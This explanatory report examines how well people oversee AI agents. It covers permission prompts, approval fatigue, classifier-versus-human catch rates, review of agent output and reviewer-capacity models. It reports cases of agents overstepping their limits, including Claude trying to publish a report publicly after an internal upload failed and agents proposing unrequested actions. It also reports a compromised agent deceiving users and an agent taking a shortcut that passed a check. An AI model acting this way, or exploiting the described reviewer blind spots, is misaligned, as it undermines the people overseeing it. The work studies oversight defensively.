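For the August experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment set up for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

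The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 commands and the testers alone stopped 6, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

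Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so the people added about 0.6 percentage points.

The testers added so little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If their misses were unrelated to the classifier's, they should have refused about 16 of those 116. The commands that the classifier allowed may have looked less alarming. A company therefore can't estimate the combined miss rate of a person and a classifier by multiplying their separate miss rates.

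### How much fatigue explains

Even early in a session, testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands and missed the rest. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. That decline looks like approval fatigue.

By a rough calculation, preventing fatigue would have reduced the number of misses by only about 4%. If testers had refused 17% of the commands throughout, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, and would still have missed about 874.

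Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. A long run of harmless prompts could also produce the low-prevalence effect. Differences between people could contribute too, because each tester saw only one planted command, and the figures compare testers who met it early with others who met it late. A tester who clicks "allow" without reading gets through prompts quickly and might be more likely to reach the fiftieth before the dangerous command appears. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the timing or how many testers were in each group.

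The early misses may have come from a habit of clicking "allow" that testers brought from other work with agents, or from reading the command without understanding it. The experiment recorded their answers but not where they looked, so it can't show whether they failed to read the command or failed to recognise the danger.

### Doubts about the experiment

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if the agent destroyed it. A command that erases a disk would be a disaster on a developer's laptop but may not matter in a disposable test environment, so some testers may have recognised the danger and approved anyway. Developers do make this distinction. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. 82% said they were more likely to grant permission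 in a controlled or isolated environment. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated may have made Anthropic's testers more careful than usual.

The experiment's results don't include a false-alarm rate for the classifier or the testers. The classifier probably didn't reach 89% by blocking indiscriminately, since its false-alarm rate was 0.4% in Anthropic's earlier test. The testers have no similar figure, so their 13.6% may not reflect any ability to recognise danger.

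Because each tester got only one command, the experiment also can't show whether one tester in seven read every prompt and the others read none, or whether everyone read about one prompt in seven. Finding the careful people could help an employer improve review, but only in the first case.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the experiment in a post announcing that auto mode would become the default. The software developer Simon Willison recalls that Anthropic's Cat Wu had told an audience the month before that, with auto mode, risks such as prompt injection were "far lower than the average human reviewer". (In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.) Wu was describing evaluations that the company had not yet published. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for a modest flaw to explain, so the comparison is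 more convincing than the exact figure of 13.6%, which may be a poor estimate of what developers catch in their own projects.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harmful actions rated 7 or higher, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred without an explicit request from the user in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

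These people were using the agent for real work, but they weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises for high-stakes changes to production systems. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give the overall rate of harm in either mode. Anthropic also doesn't report how many of the harmful actions in manual sessions had triggered an approval prompt, rather than running under a permission the user had saved earlier.

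### Reading a 97% approval rate

According to Anthropic's August post, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in March. People may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. The people still answering prompts in August may also have differed from those in March, when auto mode was new.

A high approval rate can be reasonable, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so a reviewer who refused exactly those would approve 99.2%. Developers can also undo many mistakes by restoring an earlier version of the code, and some run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. Others plan to check the result later.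 In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 74% said they manually reviewed the agent's changes.

None of this explains why testers approved a command they should have refused, unless they thought nothing in the test environment could be harmed. Despite their flaws, the planted commands are therefore better evidence of careless review than the approval rate is.

Claude Code users do push back on some requests. They reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. The rejection rates for plans and commands don't measure the same thing, because a developer may reject a safe plan simply to get a different design, whereas a command usually carries out something already agreed.

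Plans may also be easier to judge because they describe the work in words and arrive before the developer has turned to something else. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives a similar hint. Respondents who inspected marked-up file changes were less likely to approve certain risky actions, including destructive commands and access to secrets, without close review. The marked-up changes may have given them something concrete to check, or these respondents may have been more careful to begin with.

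### Permission that lasts

Many commands run without an approval prompt because the user has already given standing permission. In Claude Code, choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command saves a rule that normally applies to every future session in that project. A similar approval for file changes lasts only until the session ends.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule allowing some shell commands, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that begins with the name of a programming language such as Python. Allowing any Python command is nearly as permissive as allowing any shell command, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.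 Anthropic's post doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule.

Sixty-two percent of users had at some point chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command or used a mode that skips all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode.

Standing permissions, which let an agent run certain commands without asking, change what an approval rate measures. If users save rules for routine commands, the remaining prompts should be riskier on average, and a careful reviewer would refuse a larger share of them. Very broad rules can also let dangerous commands run without a prompt, and the approval rate doesn't count those commands.

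Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may result from fatigue. One of their interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". An impatient developer can stop the interruptions by choosing "don't ask again", but that choice then determines what the agent is allowed to do for months.

### How supervision changes with experience

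Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study found that people approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. More experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder, a technology news site, concludes from the same figures that experienced users grant the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

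Someone who approves each action individually has less reason to interrupt, so some increase in interruptions was likely once approval became automatic. The interruptions show that some people were paying attention, but not that they would have caught a dangerous command. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five common reasons Anthropic lists.

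The trend may exaggerate how much individuals change. People who reach 750 sessions are unusually heavy users and may have been more trusting from the start. Manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the rise may come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred all along. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

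Human involvement was also lower in more complex work. Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks appeared to have some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because a model classified the actions and sometimes misclassified those with no human involvement. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and that they didn't use more safeguards to compensate.

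### What independent studies found

In surveys, developers describe more careful review than Anthropic's testers showed. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. About 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, but they can do so only after noticing what kind of request it is.

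Developers reported less careful review when Wu and colleagues asked about specific actions. In all, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 70% among those who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents and 43% among those who reported none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Warning people about past incidents may therefore do little to improve their review, although in a survey, some other difference between the groups could explain the result.

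Deception by an agent can also be hard to notice in tasks without approval prompts. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with help from an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% perceived the attack. Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands at a similar rate, but the similarity doesn't mean much because a dangerous command is at least visible in the prompt, whereas the compromised agent gave misleading help with work that people had asked for.

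The closest independent comparison, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), reported a much higher figure. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or refuse each action refused those seven 59.6% of the time and allowed the actions the task required 94.1% of the time.

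This experiment does provide a false-alarm rate, of about 6%. The pooled results give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7. By these figures, Yan's participants were better than Anthropic's testers at telling which actions to refuse, and less reluctant to refuse them. The earlier rough estimate for the testers was a d′ of 0.8 and a c of 1.5, assuming they refused 3% of harmless commands.

They also had an easier job. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. More than a third of the actions went beyond the request, so people were often reminded that the agent could overstep. They had no other work to do, and took about eight seconds on average over each action. Any of these differences could have helped, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate their effects.

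The unwanted actions were also milder than the commands in Anthropic's test. Among participants who were asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people might welcome. Only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The refusal rate rises to 68% if the phone call is excluded.

However, people didn't always follow their own limits. Another group set general rules before the simulated day began. When their rules called for a prompt, participants approved 24 of 56 actions they had earlier said the agent should never take. They may have changed their minds once they saw the action in context, or given in to a request already on the screen.

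## What people catch when they watch an agent or check its finished work

Some products require a person to watch the agent at certain moments. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on some websites. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, the agent in its web browser pauses on sensitive sites, such as bank websites, to make sure the user is watching. These pauses make people look at the right time, but they still have to recognise a problem.

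### Watching a browser agent on manipulative pages

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 22 people on 16 mock websites that resembled shops, social networks and video services. Each site contained one dark pattern, a design that steers users into choices they might not otherwise make. One site, for example, had a pre-ticked box agreeing to share the user's information. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's browser agent at the time, on the other eight. The researchers did not tell the participants that the study was about manipulation.

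Averaged over the 16 sites, people avoided the trick 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when supervising an agent. Supervision raised the rate in ten tasks, lowered it in two, and made no difference in four, where everyone avoided the trick either way. Tang and colleagues report that supervision helped in 14 tasks, but that count includes the four ties. Each rate comes from only about ten to twelve people.

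The agent probably deserves much of the credit. When Operator had done the same tasks without a supervisor, it had avoided 11 of the tricks by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervised runs had their five lowest success rates on those same five tricks:

| Trick | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
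| Box already ticked | 33% | 80% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

The rate under supervision was highest, at least 91%, on the other 11 sites, where the agent hardly needed a supervisor.

Participants could also avoid a trick without noticing it. They often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Every site contained a trick, so the experiment could not measure how often the same caution would stop harmless work. When asked whether they had noticed any manipulation, participants answered "no" 66% of the time after supervising the agent and 59% after working alone.

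Supervising seems to have narrowed what people looked at. Several participants examined only the product the agent had selected or the tab it had opened. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, and eight people described switching between the two, often missing actions as they did. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

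Participants had good conditions for monitoring, because they watched recordings of Operator that they could pause and had no other work to do. Someone who was also writing a report would look at the agent less often, and the experiment didn't measure how many tricks they would catch.

### Running three tasks at once

In the first of the three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, twelve employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at the same time in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that displays a browser agent's plan, steps and screenshots. The agent had to order a pizza, list a website's tuna appetisers in a file, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium.

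Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 aquarium calculations. In six of those, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less. Only two people found out, one because the system asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

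People did not always act when they noticed something odd. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." In the pizza task, another participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the order and believed it, although the browser showed two.

### Better summaries, same misses

The other two studies removed the multitasking. People looked at the record of a finished run and judged whether the agent's answer was right. In the second study, 12 people tried three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a cited answer that linked each claim to a screenshot, and a specification that listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

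| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Cited answer | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the differences in results may reflect how hard the tasks were. But people's explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps can still include a step the agent carried out badly, and a flowchart shows which steps the agent took more clearly than how well it carried them out.

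For the final study, the researchers added a specification to the full record of the agent's steps. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the reader to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong.

Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the ordinary one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new design did not help them catch more errors. Accuracy rose because people rejected two fewer right answers.

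The new interface did make people faster and more confident. Those who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds with it and 271 with the ordinary one. When people missed an error, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.64 with the ordinary one. There were 11 misses with each interface, so the size of that increase in confidence is very uncertain, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero.

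The green ticks are a plausible cause. The researchers filled in the specification by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a tick. Participants also tended to check the parts of an answer that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. Someone who confirms that a sum is correct may feel surer of the total even if one of the prices in it was a guess. However, participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

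### Code that passes its checks

Software is stronger evidence than a summary because a developer can run it. *Looks Fine to Me* tested how well people use that opportunity. Its 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, all knew at least basic Python, and most rated themselves as intermediate programmers.

Each participant used a coding agent to write six short functions. For two of them the agent's code was correct, for two it had a visible failure with a comment explaining the problem, and for two it had a silent defect that passed the required checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing it over.

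One task was to add up what each member of a club owed. The silent defect was that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero.

People found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). The rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that wrongly merged classes scheduled back to back. Because the 39% is an average over six particular defects, it is not an estimate of what programmers catch in general.

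Rarity can't explain these misses, since a third of the tasks had a silent defect and another third had a visible failure. Nor can competing work, because participants had none. The researchers used recordings and activity logs to trace how far each person got with the 43 defects that remained:

| How far the person got | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
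| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Many of the general checks relied on the agent itself. Some participants told it to "check" the code or handle edge cases (unusual inputs), and one asked it to write tests and then ran them. Such tests can work if the person knows what they cover. Otherwise, an agent that overlooked refunds in the code may overlook them again in the tests. This risk is common because developers rarely write tests before giving an agent a task, according to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026). The agent usually writes them along with the code.

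Agents also produce silent defects that no researcher planted. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models repeatedly on 50 real software bugs. GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run, but only 44% of its fixes passed the benchmark's tests. Most of its failures were on bugs where it submitted a plausible fix in all five runs and none worked, because it misread the problem the same way each time. Comparing runs would have made such an answer look reliable. The models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but the results show why consistency is weak evidence of correctness.

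### Confidence and effort

In *Looks Fine to Me*, people rated their confidence after each task on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) in which a silent defect remained. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Asking developers whether they are sure would therefore do little to identify work that needs more review.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. They showed 86 Python programmers AI-written assertions, which are statements about what must be true when a program runs. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident in both cases. If each judgement was a simple yes or no, they wrongly rejected 26% of the correct assertions,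 which gives a d′ of about 0.6. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

People's sense of how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than their confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 16 participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher (out of 5) on the task where they had fixed the defect. The ratings were useful only for comparing a person's work with their own usual standard. People who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others.

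Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. The difference does not prove that slowing down reveals defects, because a person who finds one also has to spend time repairing it and testing the repair.

They also spent more of that time not typing, 62% compared with 43%. They may have been reading or thinking, so an employer who measured typing could mistake careful review for idleness. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished the tasks in which people found the defect.

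More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not related to the share of defects fixed.

### After a visible failure

Seeing a failure might make people check the next piece of work more carefully, though a single success seemed to end participants' caution. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the defective task came immediately after one with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the two.

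The result is fragile. Only 12 people contributed to the first figure and six to the second. The tasks also differed between the two groups, and some defects were far harder to find than others. The difference remained statistically significant after an adjustment for difficulty, but that adjustment is uncertain because there were so few results for each task.

If visible failures made people more careful, we would also expect them to find more silent defects afterwards. Participants resolved 38.9% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round of three tasks and 40% of those that came after it. This comparison is also flawed, because half of the "before" tasks were in the second round, when participants had already met a visible failure in the first. The counts also disagree slightly, since 12 plus one is 13, but 40% of 35 tasks is 14. The researchers call the evidence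 suggestive, and a larger experiment could easily find that the effect of a visible failure lasts longer or doesn't exist.

### What developers do while an agent runs

Participants in an experiment check an agent's work because that is their task, but the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had other things to do. They said they rarely watched an agent in real time. Most never set out to read its reasoning, and those who did look usually skimmed.

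Part of the reason is that the runs were short. The interviews were held in July and August 2025, when developers of production software usually gave agents small tasks. One said a run typically took a few dozen seconds to a minute. Others let agents work for 15 to 25 minutes on prototypes or larger jobs. A developer loses little by waiting for the result of a one-minute task, but the same habit leaves a long run unwatched.

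Some developers returned early when a run took unusually long or a conversation went on for too many turns, taking these as signs that the agent had gone wrong. These cues can reveal a stuck agent but would not reveal one that quickly and smoothly does the wrong thing. Correcting an agent partway through was also unreliable, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

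Most of the checking therefore happened at the end, and developers used four shortcuts to make it manageable:

| Shortcut | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Judging the work by the agent's plan | A step that the agent skipped or carried out badly |
| Treating passed tests as proof | Anything the tests do not cover |
| Skimming the code or the agent's summary | Errors that look normal |
| Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar area | Errors that only an expert would recognise |

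Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read, not as laziness. Developers also put more effort into review when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Each correction created more work because the agent might change other parts of the code, so the developer had to review everything again.

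Close reading does not make up for a lack of expertise. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said, but admitted he was no judge of Go. Another gave the same prompt to two different agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed. Agreement is useful if the agents make different mistakes, but two agents can misunderstand the task in the same way, especially if the prompt is unclear.

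The interviews explain how people who care about their work can end up accepting code they haven't really examined, but they can't show how often any shortcut led to missing an error. Most of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

### A right number from a wrong method

Scientists have the added problem that a correct result can come from an unacceptable method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. (Samir Passi also co-wrote the interview study.) The team lets the agents finish and then examines their outputs, logs and failures, rather than watching them continuously.

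In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had obtained the number. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With different flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

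Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher had a quick check, which was to graph the positions of the left and right legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one should rise on the graph as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, something went wrong before the labelling started.

The graph can still look right when every label is off by one video frame. This can happen when an agent moves data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. The program runs without an error, and the legs still alternate. Someone would have to compare individual labels with their frames to find the mistake, and they will probably do so only if they already suspect this kind of error.

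These cases come from one laboratory whose job is to find faults in agents, so they don't show how common such errors are or how many an ordinary research group would catch. Reviewing a full record can also take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

### Not looking, or looking without the right test

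In *Looks Fine to Me*, 43 defects went unresolved. In only six of these cases did people make no check of their own. In 28, about two-thirds, they checked but never ran a test that could have exposed the defect. In the other nine, they had the evidence but misread it or failed to complete the repair.

The balance is probably different in ordinary work. The participants wore eye-tracking glasses and had nothing else to do, whereas the interviewed developers left most runs unwatched. An unwatched run can hide things like the aquarium assumption, which one person learned of by chance. When people miss harm that occurs during a run, such as a deleted file, it is most likely because they aren't watching. They have more chances to notice an error that remains in finished work, so when they miss one, it is more often because they didn't know what to look for.

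*Looks Fine to Me* offers some evidence that more checking is not enough. After the first round of three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. In the second round, they resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, although they were no more likely to make extra checks (about 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second). They recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. They also seemed to choose more relevant tests, but that increase could be due to chance. Practice and the suspicion that the tasks contained traps may both have contributed to the improvement.

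A developer could read an agent's changes to a payment program three times and miss a refund error because they never thought about refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it in perhaps a minute.

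## Deciding which agent actions a person should review

An employer who wants people to review an agent's actions can start by working out how many actions they have time for:

reviewer hours needed per hour = agents × actions per hour × share escalated × seconds per review ÷ 3,600

Escalation means passing an action to a person for a decision instead of letting it run. Suppose a team runs ten agents that each take 12 actions a minute, or 7,200 actions an hour in total. If the team escalates 5% of these and each review takes 30 seconds, each hour of agent activity creates 360 reviews, or three hours of work, so three people would have to review without a pause to keep up.

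A developer with just one of these agents would get 36 prompts an hour and spend 18 minutes answering them. If the developer also needs a minute after each prompt to resume work on the report, the total is 54 minutes.

Prompts also arrive unevenly, so they queue. If reviews average 30 seconds and prompts arrive at random, then in the simplest queueing model a prompt waits about 30 seconds on average when the reviewer is busy half the time, and four and a half minutes when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time. The agent sits idle during that wait.

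*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. An approval prompt is harder to leave unanswered because the agent stops until someone responds, so an overloaded reviewer is more likely to spend less time on each one. One person reviewing all 360 prompts has ten seconds for each.

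Clearer prompts can shorten reviews without making them careless. Participants in Yan's experiment read plain-language descriptions and took about eight seconds per action. At that speed, the 360 reviews would take 48 minutes. But the number of agents can grow faster than prompts can improve. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), one failure to expect when many agents interact is that oversight reaches capacity before people can intervene.

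### A model of a tiring reviewer

The formula assumes that the 300th review of the day is as good as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets worse with each review. The simulation used 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan had labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to the simulated reviewer.

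The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their reliability drops. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to 0.5 at the 50th and a minimum of 0.2 at the 65th.

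Dangerous actions can get through either because the threshold lets them run or because the reviewer misses them. Escalating more actions reduces the first problem and worsens the second, so the safest policy lies somewhere in between:

| Capacity (C) | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
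| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan counts 83 actions as dangerous, combining those that needed approval with those that should have been blocked. With a reviewer capacity of 25, about 35 of the 83 got through at the best escalation rate, and about 47 got through when every action went to the reviewer.

The formula shows when one more review does harm. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of being dangerous and the reviewer's reliability is 0.9. Reviewing it catches 0.09 dangerous actions on average, but makes the reviewer 0.02 less reliable on each later action until reliability reaches its floor. If ten of those later actions are dangerous, the reviewer catches 0.2 fewer of them on average, which outweighs the gain. If only one is dangerous, the loss is 0.02 and the extra review is worth doing.

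The result follows from the assumed curve, as Turan acknowledges. Nobody fitted the curve to data from real reviewers. The model also assumes the reviewer has no chance to recover. If five fresh reviewers took 25 actions each, the same formula would predict that nothing gets through, even with every action escalated. The model therefore supports limiting how many reviews one person does in a row more than it supports limiting the total.

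Two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. When dangerous actions are rarer, a reviewer could miss a larger share of them (the low-prevalence effect). Each routine review would also be followed by fewer dangerous actions that it could lead the reviewer to miss.

The least realistic assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Anthropic's paid testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Multiplying the whole reliability curve by 0.17 reduces the share caught in the same proportion. With a capacity of 25, the best escalation rate is still 64%, but reviewers would catch only about 10% of the danger at that rate and 7% at full escalation. At least 90% gets through either way, so choosing the best rate makes little difference.

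If reviewers catch few dangerous actions even when they are fresh, their employer would gain more from helping them recognise danger than from changing how many prompts they review. Until reviewers get better at this, their approval is weak evidence that an action is safe, and dangerous actions need another safeguard.

Deciding which actions are risky is also difficult. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but they would probably interpret a rule such as "escalate anything risky" differently from one another.

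### How much attention each design needs

The ten agents in the earlier illustration make it possible to compare ways of arranging review. Except for plans, the table allows 30 seconds per action:

| What people review | Decisions an hour | Review time an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 7,200 | 60 hours |
| 5% of actions, one at a time | 360 | 3 hours |
| The same 5%, in batches of 12 | 30 | 3 hours |
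| Plans only (two per agent, three minutes each) | 20 | 1 hour |
| Irreversible actions only | 58 | 29 minutes |
| Irreversible actions, by two people | 115 | 58 minutes |
| Actions that a classifier blocks | 35 | 17 minutes |
| Nothing, with the agents in sandboxes | 0 | None, apart from set-up |

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they review, but that rate doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch. A plan also can't cover everything an agent does when something goes wrong. In one case Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Someone who had approved a plan to upload the report internally would have had no warning that Claude might try to make it public.

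Asking a person to review only irreversible actions saves a great deal of time. The figure of 58 reviews an hour is based on Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agent actions appear irreversible. Dangerous actions would also make up a larger share of reviews. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous and all the dangerous ones are irreversible, 1 in 8 reviews would involve a dangerous action. However, the 0.8% estimate doesn't measure how many of these a person would catch.

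The software also has to identify irreversible actions, which may not be possible from the command alone. Sending code to a shared repository is routine if the repository is private, but it leaks the code if the repository is public. Anthropic therefore has its classifier check the destination first. A person asked to approve the action would also need to know the destination.

An agent that works in batches finishes a unit of work and then presents all of it for review. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people can judge related actions together. For example, reading a password file and publishing a file might each look harmless alone, but not when one follows the other. Batching also reduces the time people spend switching between tasks, though they still have as much to read. If each return to other work takes a minute, switching takes six hours with 360 separate prompts and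 half an hour with 30 batches.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test batching. The closest evidence so far is Wu and colleagues' finding that developers who inspected marked-up file changes were less likely to approve some risky actions without close review. Batching is also unsuitable for actions that are both urgent and irreversible.

A sandbox limits the damage a careless approval can cause. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but says they take a lot of work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. This is a developer's account and does not measure how much harm sandboxes prevent.

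Undo gives people more time to notice a mistake. Someone who looks every ten minutes will hardly ever stop a deletion that takes five seconds, but if the system keeps deleted files for a day, they have a day to find the mistake. Whether they catch it then depends mainly on whether they recognise it. In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without a classifier check, partly because developers can review those edits in version control, which keeps earlier copies. But undo can't retrieve a leaked password, and it doesn't help with a defect that nobody notices.

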